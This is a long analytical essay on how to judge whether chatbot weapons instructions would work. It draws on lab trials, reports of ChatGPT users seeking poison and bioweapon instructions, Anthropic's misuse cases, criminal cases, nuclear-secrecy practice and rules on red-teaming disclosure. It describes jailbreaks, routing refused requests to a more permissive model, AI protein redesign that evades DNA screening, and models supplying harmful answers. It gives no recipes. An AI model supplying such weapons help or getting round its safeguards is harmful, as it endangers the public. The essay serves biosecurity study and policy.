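AI systems also produce biological designs, which can look right on a computer but fail in the lab. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that this software did not reliably detect them. The researchers then developed software updates that greatly improved detection. They worked entirely on computers, so they could not show whether the redesigned proteins would still function.

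In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins as stand-ins to test in a laboratory whether AI design tools could rewrite a protein so that it kept its activity and escaped detection. They concluded that current tools were not yet powerful enough to do this reliably. At least two of the scientists, Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, had worked on the original computer study, so they were testing how serious their own warning was.

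The result makes the flaw in the screening software look less dangerous than the computer study alone might suggest, but not harmless. "Not reliably" means that a redesigned protein could still work occasionally. Ikonomova and colleagues also found that testing the redesigned proteins took considerable time, skill and money, and an attacker would need much of the same to find out which designs worked. It is also uncertain whether the result for the harmless stand-in applies to a dangerous protein. Some proteins tolerate changes better than others, so the dangerous one could be easier or harder to redesign.

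*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) claims in its abstract end-to-end physical verification of AI-generated designs, but its introduction says physical synthesis was "not executed due to biosafety compliance".

### Laboratory results and expert judgement

Experts who had only read what models write were often more impressed than the laboratory results justify. After models outscored virologists on the written Virology Capabilities Test, TIME ran the headline *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* (2025), although the test involved no laboratory work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* acknowledged doubts about whether high scores on theory carry over to practice, but said the virology test "appears to address those doubts". The novices' trial did not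 support that much confidence, at least for beginners. Zhang and colleagues had found that chatbots more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks, a far clearer benefit than any seen in the laboratory.

Brent and McKelvey concluded from their poliovirus dialogues that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. In the laboratory test, 73 of 77 novices did not complete the core tasks, even with newer models, a simpler and harmless virus, and a fully stocked laboratory. This result counts against the conclusion for beginners with two months to work, but it is little evidence about users with training. The novices also received an hourly wage and a completion bonus, which may not reproduce the motivation Brent and McKelvey wrote about.

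Experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without it would finish this trial. Both figures were much too high, so the forecasters clearly underestimated how difficult the work is for a beginner. But together the figures imply that AI would make a novice 2.25 times as likely to succeed, and this ratio lies inside both of the trial's intervals. The trial was too small to show that the forecasters were wrong about how much AI helps.

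The UK institute's results are more favorable to judging instructions from their text. Its laboratory work supported the scores for at least some protocols, so a careful reading can identify instructions that work for some people. A novice may still fail with the same instructions, and the written score does not measure how often that happens.

The novices' trial may allow a direct comparison between expert judgments and actual results. Hong and colleagues logged what participants asked and what the models answered, and recorded who succeeded at each task. Specialists who didn't know the outcomes could read the advice each person received and predict whether that person would succeed with it. Their predictions would show how often experts approve instructions that then fail when novices attempt a harmless task.

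## Evidence from real users and criminal cases

Chat logs from real users show what people ask when nobody has set them a task, whereas volunteers in laboratory trials act out a role and red-teamers pick questions they expect to be revealing. A criminal case may also show what somebody made. But neither source has a comparison group, and the public usually learns about the chatbot's answers from a company, newspaper or police force that has read them in private.

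### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about making and using poisons and biological weapons. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), such questions surged after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in summer 2025. A Ukrainian summary, Glavcom's *ChatGPT видавав інструкції зі створення біозброї сотням користувачів*, attributes the Journal's account to people familiar with the situation and adds that, according to OpenAI, most of the requests concerned poisons.

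Researchers have mostly tested biological tasks, not the kinds of questions these users mostly asked. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was about building a virus, and the planning trials were about biological attacks. A poison doesn't have to be kept alive, and the Aum Shinrikyo case suggests that a recipe is more useful in chemistry than in biology. A trial in which beginners fail to build a virus therefore gives little reassurance about these users' questions.

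Experts in biology and terrorism read some of the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", which may mean only that each step was correct. OpenAI employees said that a high school biology student could follow the instructions. They were describing how easy the text was, and they may not have been biologists. "Follow" is also ambiguous. The Turkish outlet DonanımHaber took it to mean "understand", while another, Yeniçağ, took it to mean "carry out" in the opening of its report.

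Some later reports attributed the employees' remark to the experts. Herald Business wrote that the experts had found answers both lethally accurate and simple enough for someone with high school biology. A Russian-language report, *ChatGPT и биооружие*, also said the reviewers had described the information as basic, and Yeniçağ combined the two statements. CybersecAsia, Glavcom, DonanımHaber and The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* attributed the remark to the employees. The merged version sounds like an expert finding that a beginner could make a weapon, which is a stronger claim than either group made in the other accounts.

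Hundreds of people asked for instructions, and some of them got step-by-step guides, according to The Decoder. Glavcom reported in its headline that ChatGPT gave instructions to hundreds. None of these accounts specifies how many answers the experts read, who chose them, or what share the experts called accurate, so the experts' verdict may describe only the most worrying answers.

The users' motives are just as uncertain. The Russian-language report says these were real attempts to get harmful information, not OpenAI's internal tests, but outside testers also use ordinary accounts. The New York Times reports that Kevin Esvelt sometimes uses an invented identity when he questions chatbots. Anyone who saw only those chats might take him for an attacker.

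An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger", and that it trains its models to refuse requests for harmful instructions and evaluates every model before release. According to DonanımHaber, OpenAI also said it has systems to detect and block attempts to get harmful biological information. OpenAI did not dispute the experts' verdict in these statements. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had rated GPT-5 high-risk in summer 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The company lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers.

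OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the police, which limited the evidence. After a ban, the company can no longer see what a user does, and without a police investigation nobody searches a home or tests a sample. It is unclear from coverage of the Journal's report whether any of these users tried to make anything.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

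| Research | What Claude did | What worried Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Refused to help with a grant application, but later edited research documents | The project would make the virus more harmful, at a military institute |
| Bird flu | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text | The virus could become a pandemic threat, and the group probably had samples |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | The research concerned how the viruses evade immunity |
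| Animal venoms | Helped build a collection of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones | The system could design paralysing compounds as well as painkillers |
| Toxins | Helped redesign toxins on a computer and write progress reports | The researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague |

Anthropic based its concern on the subject of the research, the institution behind it and the efforts to hide it, without anyone having to judge whether a recipe would work. With a beginner, the main doubt is whether the person could carry out the instructions, but these users were trained scientists. An expert could be certain that their methods worked and still not know whether the methods were for a vaccine or a weapon.

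Hiding from Anthropic is weak evidence of bad intent, because the company does not offer Claude in the regions where these scientists worked, and someone there who wanted it for harmless research would also have to get around the restrictions. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

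A more specific warning sign in the chikungunya case is that the researchers used a platform whose developer built a way to send a rival's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. That shows determination to get an answer, but a vaccine researcher tired of refusals might want the same thing. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

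Two outside specialists, Andrew Weber and the microbiologist Susan Monarez, read the report before publication. Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, which goes further than Anthropic did. He may know things about state programmes that make his reading likely, and he told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop such weapons. But Volz says that the two specialists reviewed the report, which is a company's summary, and does not mention their seeing the conversations behind it.

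News coverage differed on the same point. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* stressed that the company was not alleging intent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

Anthropic also estimated how much Claude helped. In the bird flu case, it called the uplift limited because its safeguards confined the researcher to weaker models, which mostly gave clerical help with data and some ideas for studies. In the orthopoxvirus case, a much stronger model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The scientist may have saved weeks of writing, but nobody measured how long the application would have taken without Claude, or whether it would have been worse. Anthropic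 took the five cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of persistent efforts to use its models for dual-use research.

The same report has one case with a visible outcome. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired it. The test appears to have failed, because the group came back to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic does not say whether the cause was the software, the hardware or errors in assembly. The company banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that do not need Claude, so Anthropic might not see a later success.

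### The ricin arrest in Gujarat

In November 2025, the Anti-Terrorism Squad of Gujarat, a state in western India, arrested Ahmed Mohiuddin Saiyed, a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad (The New York Times dates the arrest to August). Police accuse him of preparing the poison ricin for an attack on behalf of Islamic State. A lead investigator told the Times that Saiyed had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches.

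The newspaper presented the case as a sign that malicious people already use the technology, but it is weaker evidence that the technology helps them. Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) reports that Saiyed followed detailed instructions from his handler and used ChatGPT and search engines to research materials and sources. The chatbot may have helped him find materials while the handler supplied the method. OpenAI said that, judging from public reports, Saiyed had looked for information that was already online. Google said it did not know enough to comment.

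The result is also unclear. In ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, an official close to the investigation said that Saiyed had not finished making the poison, and that forensic scientists had samples and would determine how pure it was. "However, their process seemed to be perfect," he added, before the laboratory had reported. Gujarat officials also told ThePrint that this was perhaps the first time any Indian law enforcement agency had dealt with ricin, so he probably had no earlier case to compare it with.

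India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) took over the case in January 2026 and charged Saiyed and two other men in May. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) says Saiyed allegedly turned his home into a secret laboratory, but does not mention a chatbot or any test results. Nobody outside the investigation can yet tell what ChatGPT's answers to Saiyed contained, whether he followed them, or whether what he made was poisonous.

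### A bomb-maker's demonstration

On 10 November 2025, three days after that arrest, a car bomb exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi. The Week (2026) reports that it killed the driver and 11 other people and injured 29. Investigators found no link with the ricin case. The NIA's chargesheet alleges that Jasir Bilal Wani made explosive devices for the group. According to The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026), he allegedly learned about bombs and rockets from ChatGPT and YouTube.

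Telangana Today (2026) reports that Wani showed a team of bomb disposal experts, in a controlled simulation, that he could build working rocket devices from materials on general sale. The experts could watch him do the work, which reviewers who only read a transcript cannot do. By then, however, he had also studied online tutorials and tested devices in forests with other members of the group. The demonstration is evidence of what he could do after all of this, and nobody has published a way to work out how much ChatGPT contributed.

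Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) called the case a "concrete data point" and said that Wani had consulted a chatbot as part of a plot that killed eleven people. That matches the plot as the NIA describes it, but the same article says that he used ChatGPT to research rocket devices, and the attacker used a car bomb. Deccan Chronicle's *NIA* links Wani to the explosion in a different way, reporting that he allegedly ordered parts online that went into the bomb's trigger. These reports do not say whether ChatGPT had any role in choosing the parts, so its contribution to the deaths is unknown and could be zero.

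### How forensic examiners judge whether something works

Forensic examiners start with physical evidence. They can identify a suspected poison and measure its purity and quantity, which together indicate how many people it could harm. They can also check whether a device's parts would work together and examine what remains of earlier tests, such as the remnants the NIA seized in the Red Fort case.

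A written recipe can guide this work but can't replace it. The College of Policing describes a British case, with no chatbot involved, in which doctors did not know what an attacker had injected into a victim. Police searched the suspect's home and found a recipe for ricin and suitable materials, but also other poisons and a needle labelled with the name of a different chemical. The recipe showed that the suspect was interested in ricin, but it didn't establish what was in the victim's body. Police contacted the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

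An examiner is less likely than a reader of transcripts to overlook a missing step, because a step the suspect left out can affect the product. But the examiner sees only one attempt by one person, and has to work out where that person's knowledge came from.

| What the examiner finds | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A product that works | This person could make it with all the help they had | Whether the chatbot's help mattered |
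| A product that doesn't work | This attempt failed | Whether the instructions or the person were at fault |
| An unfinished product | The person had started | Whether the finished product would have worked |

The Gujarat case belongs in the last row. Even if the laboratory finds the samples harmless, the instructions could still have been correct, because the police interrupted the work.

An examiner with the suspect's full chat history could look for unusual mistakes. If a chatbot gave a strange wrong figure and the same figure appears in the suspect's handwritten notes, the suspect probably copied it from the chat. A correct figure would be much weaker evidence, because the suspect could have found it in many places. A chatbot's errors may therefore be the best evidence that it influenced the suspect, even though they are the parts of its advice that helped least.

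### Only the detected cases

All these cases are known only because somebody noticed them. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, of whom 900 are careless beginners and 100 are skilled and careful. If the company detects half of the beginners but only 5% of the skilled users, it will find 450 beginners and five skilled users. Skilled people would make up 10% of those who asked but only about 1% of those it found, so anyone who judged the danger from the detected cases would conclude that almost all such users are amateurs.

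Publication can distort the picture in the opposite direction. Anthropic says that the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The five biology cases are therefore the most striking of those the company detected, and it detected only part of what happened.

How a company looks for misuse also affects what it finds. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. According to BGR, OpenAI planned in 2025 to have automated systems flag risky biological activity for a person to review, and might involve the police in "egregious cases". Anthropic's biological filter is designed to catch help with known weapons, so it let through most of the work in the venom and toxin cases. The company banned those accounts for evading its regional restrictions. It might never have noticed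 a scientist doing the same work from a permitted country.

No company can see everything its users do elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that people who misuse its models seldom stay on one platform and may use different models for different parts of the work. A company may therefore see a harmless question but not the dangerous one that the user then asks another company's model. NBC News, in a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces, points out that developers have far less control over models that users can download. If someone runs such a model on a private computer, the developer can't inspect the conversation.

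Police find a different group of people. Observer Research Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Terror Plot* says the Gujarat arrest came after police received intelligence, and ThePrint describes a confidential tip-off. Neither account mentions a warning from an AI company. In cases like this, a suspect's contacts or purchases attract attention first, and investigators learn about the chatbot use afterwards. People who asked a chatbot, got bad advice and gave up are unlikely to appear in police files, so criminal cases will tend to make chatbots look more useful than they are.

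If half of all adults use a chatbot, investigators should expect to find one on about half of bomb-makers' phones, even if it never helped any of them. A rise in such discoveries could mean only that more people use chatbots. To learn whether chatbots make attacks more likely or more successful, researchers would need to compare plotters who used one with similar plotters who did not, and there are too few known cases for that.

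Companies have far more conversations than the police have cases, so they could do more to reduce the selection problem. Anthropic's 30-day search is a useful model because it covered a defined period and counted both ordinary and worrying research. The company could also publish the number of accounts it examined and have outside experts read a random sample of those it considered harmless. The search would still miss anyone Anthropic could not connect to one of the institutions.

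## Legal and ethical limits on checking and confirming

The better experts become at judging a chatbot's instructions, the riskier it is to publish their judgments. A chatbot can write many recipes for the same weapon, and most of them may fail. Would-be attackers without training usually can't tell which ones work, so an expert who publicly confirms that a particular recipe works gives them information they lacked. Public confirmation is therefore an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from spreading true information.

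Suppose an attacker has 20 recipes, only one of which works, and each takes a month to try. Finding the one that works by trying them in random order would take ten or eleven months on average. A perfectly reliable expert's public verdict would cut that to one month. Even a recipe approved by the error-prone expert in the earlier example would be nearly three times as likely to work as one picked at random. A precise statement by a well-qualified reviewer about a particular text is the best evidence for the public and also the most useful to an attacker.

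Explaining why a recipe fails can be worse than approving one, because an expert who says what is missing from a step has repaired the recipe. Saying only that it fails rules out one candidate for an attacker. Stef Batalis explained a failure without fixing it when she told NBC News that the steps seemed to come from different sources.

Publishing compliance rates is much less hazardous than publishing whether the answers are correct. A published rate saves an attacker little work because anyone can find out in a few minutes whether a chatbot will answer a question, while checking that the answer is correct takes expertise or a laboratory.

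Test designers also have to avoid creating hazardous knowledge. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes SecureBio questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, which serve as a proxy for the creative work of designing a new weapon. The model scored 60%, while biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Anthropic called the test a weak signal because nobody knows what score would indicate real danger. Scores on questions about actual weapons would be easier to interpret, but someone would have to write down hazardous answers to create the test.

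### Nuclear secrecy and the hydrogen bomb article

Governments with nuclear weapons have had this problem for decades. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material, or on using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the definition covers it as soon as it exists, whoever creates it. Read literally, the definition would cover a correct weapon design that a chatbot wrote.

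Energy Department policy tells people with access to these secrets not to confirm or deny classified information that appears in public, or to comment on its accuracy. The policy has to cover denials as well as confirmations, because denying false claims helps people identify the true ones. Suppose 100 rumours about a weapon are circulating and ten are true. If officials denied the 90 false ones and kept silent about the rest, their silence would identify every true one. Even if they denied only half of the false ones, the chance that a remaining rumour was true would rise from 10% to 18%. Officials therefore have to give the same answer about every claim, including obviously false ones.

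The policy also stops cleared experts from reassuring anyone. If a newspaper shows a transcript to five former weapons designers and all five refuse to comment, it has learned nothing about the transcript. A physicist without a clearance can speak freely but has never seen a real design to compare the transcript with.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, compiled from public sources, on how the hydrogen bomb works. The editors asked the Energy Department to check the article's technical accuracy. The department replied that it contained Restricted Data, and then sued to stop publication. In March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing it. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law could stop someone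 who had used only public sources from publishing.

By suing, the government revealed that at least part of Morland's article was right, which readers could not have learned from the article alone. It did not confirm the whole description, and Morland published corrections a month after the article finally appeared. A government that rushed to suppress a chatbot transcript would draw attention to it in the same way.

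### Testing Claude against nuclear secrets

An AI company can't properly check its model's nuclear answers on its own, because the people who know the right answers are not free to share them. Anthropic has instead relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the American nuclear arsenal. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

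According to the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations itself and doesn't publish NNSA's results. NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic may never learn which of Claude's answers were correct.

The two organisations still built a safeguard. Anthropic says that after a year of testing, NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote it at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, which used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

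NNSA could do all this without telling Anthropic whether any answer would work. It only had to label conversations as concerning or benign, which depends largely on what the user is trying to do. The safeguard is also less likely to leak secrets because it reacts to the whole subject. If it blocked only correct answers, a user could keep changing a design until it was blocked, and would then know that the design was right.

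The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, whereas Anthropic says nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use. If the test used 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 4% at 95% confidence. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which a later review step recognised as harmless.

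Only a government can provide this kind of check, so a political dispute can interrupt it. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. The dispute had nothing to do with the quality of the nuclear testing. The table of contents in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, published that July, lists chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear section, so it is unclear whether the testing continued.

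In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing environment for Secret and Restricted Data, created with Amazon Web Services. It might make it easier to test AI models against classified information, but it would not make the results easier to publish.

### What treaties and licences permit

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids member states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids equipment designed to deliver them in war. The treaty does not stop an expert from reading a transcript. It also allows protective work, so a government could argue that testing a chatbot's instructions is defensive.

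People disagree about how far that argument goes. In 2001 the public learned of two secret American projects that had tested what an enemy could do. In Project Bacchus, a small team built a production plant from commercially available equipment and used it to make a harmless relative of anthrax. In Clear Vision, the CIA had copies of a Soviet bomblet built and tested without live agent. American officials considered both projects defensive, but some arms-control specialists thought that building the bomblet broke the treaty, whatever its purpose. Bacchus is the better model for checking instructions because it used a proxy task and did not involve a weapon, though it showed only what a government team could do.

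The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has more detailed rules. It lists the chemicals of greatest concern, including nerve agents, and allows countries to make them only in small amounts for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most of this work must take place in facilities that the country has approved and declared to international inspectors. A red-teaming company could not lawfully make even a small amount of a nerve agent in a rented laboratory to check whether a recipe works.

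National laws apply these limits to individuals and companies. American laboratories must register before they work with the pathogens and toxins the government calls select agents, and their staff need security checks. Some experiments also require approval in advance. The rules cover certain genetic material that could be used to produce a listed virus, so a tester can't avoid them by stopping just before making the virus.

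| Way of checking biological or chemical instructions | Usual position in the United States |
|---|---|
| An expert reads them | Lawful, unless the expert is knowingly helping an attacker |
| A tester shares them with a foreign reviewer | May need an export licence if they contain controlled technology that nobody has published |
| Volunteers attempt a harmless proxy task | Allowed under ordinary laboratory safety rules |
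| A laboratory makes the agent | Needs a peaceful purpose and, for listed agents, registration or an approved facility |
| Somebody builds a working weapon | A serious crime |

Private testers can therefore lawfully check instructions only by reading them and running proxy tasks, and the results of these checks are the hardest to apply to a real weapon. A government laboratory could lawfully go further in some cases, but it would need a strong reason to make a dangerous agent just to learn whether a chatbot's instructions work, and it would probably classify the result.

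### Legal risks for testers and reviewers

Most criminal laws on weapons information depend on intent. A US federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information on making one, if the speaker intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime or knows the recipient plans to use it that way. A virologist who reads a transcript for a newspaper has no such intent. A reviewer who helps an anonymous stranger correct a recipe is in a weaker position, because a prosecutor may ask what the reviewer knew about the stranger.

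British law puts more of the burden on the person who holds the document. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or viewing it online, can be a crime even without any plan to use it. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 the Act has expressly recognised journalism and academic research as examples. A freelance tester who keeps dangerous transcripts at home might also have a reasonable excuse, but would be wise to get the purpose of the work in writing first.

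Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually breaches the company's terms of use and may lose the account or face a claim under laws against unauthorised access to computers. The US Supreme Court narrowed the main federal law of this kind in 2021, and the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy covers research into flaws in computer security, and it's uncertain whether getting a chatbot to describe a weapon would count.

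In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour to people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Companies would promise not to sue these testers and would stop suspending their accounts. Suspension is probably the more common problem for outside testers. It can end a project immediately, while a lawsuit is unlikely and would bring the company bad publicity.

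Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models and publish what they find. The promise applies only if the evaluators meet certain conditions, one of which is that they must not intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. A company could argue that collecting weapons instructions is such an activity, so testers in this field should ask for written permission that names the subject, although neither that permission nor the promise can protect them from criminal law.

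### Repairing models without guiding attackers

Publicity can force a developer to repair a flaw it might otherwise ignore. Kevin Esvelt told The New York Times, "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." He and other scientists hope public scrutiny will encourage companies to make their products safer. Private warnings may not be enough. David Relman's client added some safeguards after his test, but he considered them inadequate. NBC News reported its jailbreak to OpenAI, but the flaw still appeared unfixed in several models when the story came out. Voters and legislators also can't respond to a danger that only companies know about.

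The best argument against publicity is that it can't be undone. Esvelt and his colleagues also worry about this, and told The New York Times that news articles could give attackers a road map. In computer security, researchers commonly report a flaw privately, give the company a fixed period to repair it, often 90 days, and then publish. By then the flaw is usually of little use, at least on updated machines. That approach suits a jailbreak, because a developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but not a recipe, because no software update can stop a correct recipe from working.

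Much of the benefit of publicity does not require publicly confirming that a particular text would work. A story that a model helped with a biological weapon in 49% of attempts puts pressure on its developer whether or not the help was any good. Experts can tell the developer and the government privately which answers would work. The public can then learn which model failed, how often, and what kind of expert was worried, without the disclosure helping an attacker choose a recipe.

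The weakness of this compromise is that readers cannot judge a company's claim that the text was harmless. Google and Anthropic disputed the importance of the answers that scientists shared with The New York Times. A third party that both sides trust could read the transcript and publish a limited finding, such as whether the company's reply was fair. The STREAM reporting standard already allows a similar arrangement for sensitive details.

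Choosing between reporting a flaw privately and publishing it is harder with downloadable models, because the developer can't repair the copies people already have. A private report therefore does little to reduce the danger from those copies. Publishing the flaw doesn't fix them either, but it may persuade the developer to test its next model more carefully before release. With these models, it makes sense to publish the compliance rate and keep the method and the verdicts on individual answers private indefinitely.

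Developers have published expert verdicts without identifying the plans. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts create catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate their feasibility from 0 to 3, where 3 means that a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant changes. The company published the ratings and said that the experts considered the scenarios "largely feasible", but it did not describe them. It also reported the kinds of mistakes the model made, such as quantities wrong by a factor of ten and doses that turned out to be guesses. This gives readers a useful picture of the model's weaknesses without telling an attacker anything except that its numbers are unreliable.

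### Handling a dangerous transcript

A tester who obtains a worrying answer should tell the developer before anyone else, through a channel meant for such reports, and keep as few copies of the answer as possible. NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI after the company asked the public to submit vulnerabilities. If the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, the tester should tell all of them before publishing, because a report about one model will lead people to try the jailbreak on the others.

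Reviewers should see only what they need to answer their question. An expert can check one technical claim from a paragraph without knowing which weapon it concerns, but can't tell from an excerpt whether the complete instructions would work. A sensible arrangement would be to send excerpts to several specialists and let one trusted reviewer read the complete text on a computer that the tester controls. The tester should also ask whether anyone needs to know if the complete instructions would work, since a newspaper that only wants to show that a safeguard failed may not need to know.

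Published accounts can leave out the name of the agent, the wording of the prompts and anything else that would help a reader reconstruct the answer. But withholding the prompts can make results harder to interpret, because the wording of instructions can affect how often attacks succeed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some published their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. The researchers then ran 22,500 automated attacks, changing the instructions but keeping the attacking model and its method the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm explicitly.

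Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a red-teaming result without knowing the instructions behind it. They suggest a minimum disclosure that would also suit weapons research. A tester can describe the instructions along 13 dimensions, including their length, how narrowly they defined the subject, whether they contained examples, how expert the testers were and how much time they had. None of this would give an attacker a working prompt. Another laboratory could use such a description to tell whether two studies were comparable, though not to repeat the exercise exactly.

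When a developer removes passages from a report, readers need to know why it removed each one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the full internal version contains information that could enable threat actors, as well as company secrets and preliminary analyses. Only the first concerns public safety. If a developer labelled each cut with its reason, an outside body could check whether the developer was using public safety as an excuse to protect its business.

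Experts should be able to refuse the work, preferably before they read anything. If a virologist comments freely on nine transcripts but declines to discuss the tenth because it is too dangerous, anyone who hears about the refusal will guess that the tenth would work. A newspaper can prevent this by agreeing with its reviewers beforehand on what it will report, and by not mentioning who declined. For the same reason, officials who guard nuclear secrets refuse to comment on any rumour.

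Reading this material can also be distressing. Relman was working alone at home one evening when a chatbot described how to release a modified pathogen in a transit system. Despite his long experience of biological threats, he was so shaken that he went for a walk to clear his head. Companies have learned from social media that people who review harmful material for a living can suffer lasting psychological harm, and Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by its American content moderators. Weapons experts are probably at lower risk because they usually read text rather than watch violent videos, and may do so for days rather than years, though a plan they believe would work may be harder to forget.

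Organisers could limit the hours reviewers spend on the most disturbing scenarios, have them work in pairs, and pay them in full if they stop early. They should also offer counselling with someone who is allowed to hear about the work, because a reviewer under a strict confidentiality agreement may otherwise have nobody to talk to. Anthropic says its contracts with outside platforms include wellness standards for the crowd workers who help to train and test its models through those platforms. A virologist the company hires directly would need similar protection in a consulting contract.

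### Confidentiality, payment and reprisal

A confidentiality agreement that keeps a dangerous recipe from the public can also protect a company from embarrassment. Relman's agreement stopped him from naming the chatbot, so readers of his account could not avoid it, ask its developer to respond or find out whether a later version was safer. Naming a product does not give people instructions for causing harm, as publishing a correct protocol would, although it does help an attacker know which chatbot to try.

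A better contract would require the expert to keep hazardous details secret permanently, but would let them name the product and state a general conclusion after the developer had had time to respond. The EU's Code of Practice moves in this direction. Under the disclosure procedures it requires, a developer normally can't delay an independent evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. The developer can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

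Developers have to pay experts, since few can give up weeks of work for nothing, but an expert who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer. A developer can reduce this pressure by agreeing a fixed fee in advance, paying it through an independent organisation and letting that organisation choose the reviewers. The expert's report should also go to someone outside the product team, because people trying to launch a product can easily ignore a warning that only they receive.

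Fear of reprisal can distort what the public hears even if every expert is honest. Suppose ten experts test a model, and five are alarmed and five reassured. If three of the alarmed experts keep quiet to protect their careers, the public hears from two alarmed experts and five reassured ones. The scientist who got virus instructions from Google's Deep Research tool asked The New York Times not to name him because he feared professional reprisal. Anonymity let him speak, but readers couldn't check his expertise or interests.

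Journalists may select in the opposite direction, since an alarmed expert makes a better story. An organiser could correct for both problems by collecting every reviewer's verdict in writing and publishing the totals without names. Readers would then know, for example, that five out of ten reviewers were alarmed, even if none of the five wanted to give an interview.

### What laws require of outside evaluators

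Most of these protections and much outside testing are voluntary. Sarah Meyers West of the AI Now Institute told NBC News that companies "can't be left to do their own homework". Laws in Europe and California now cover part of this work, though they differ in how much they require of outsiders.

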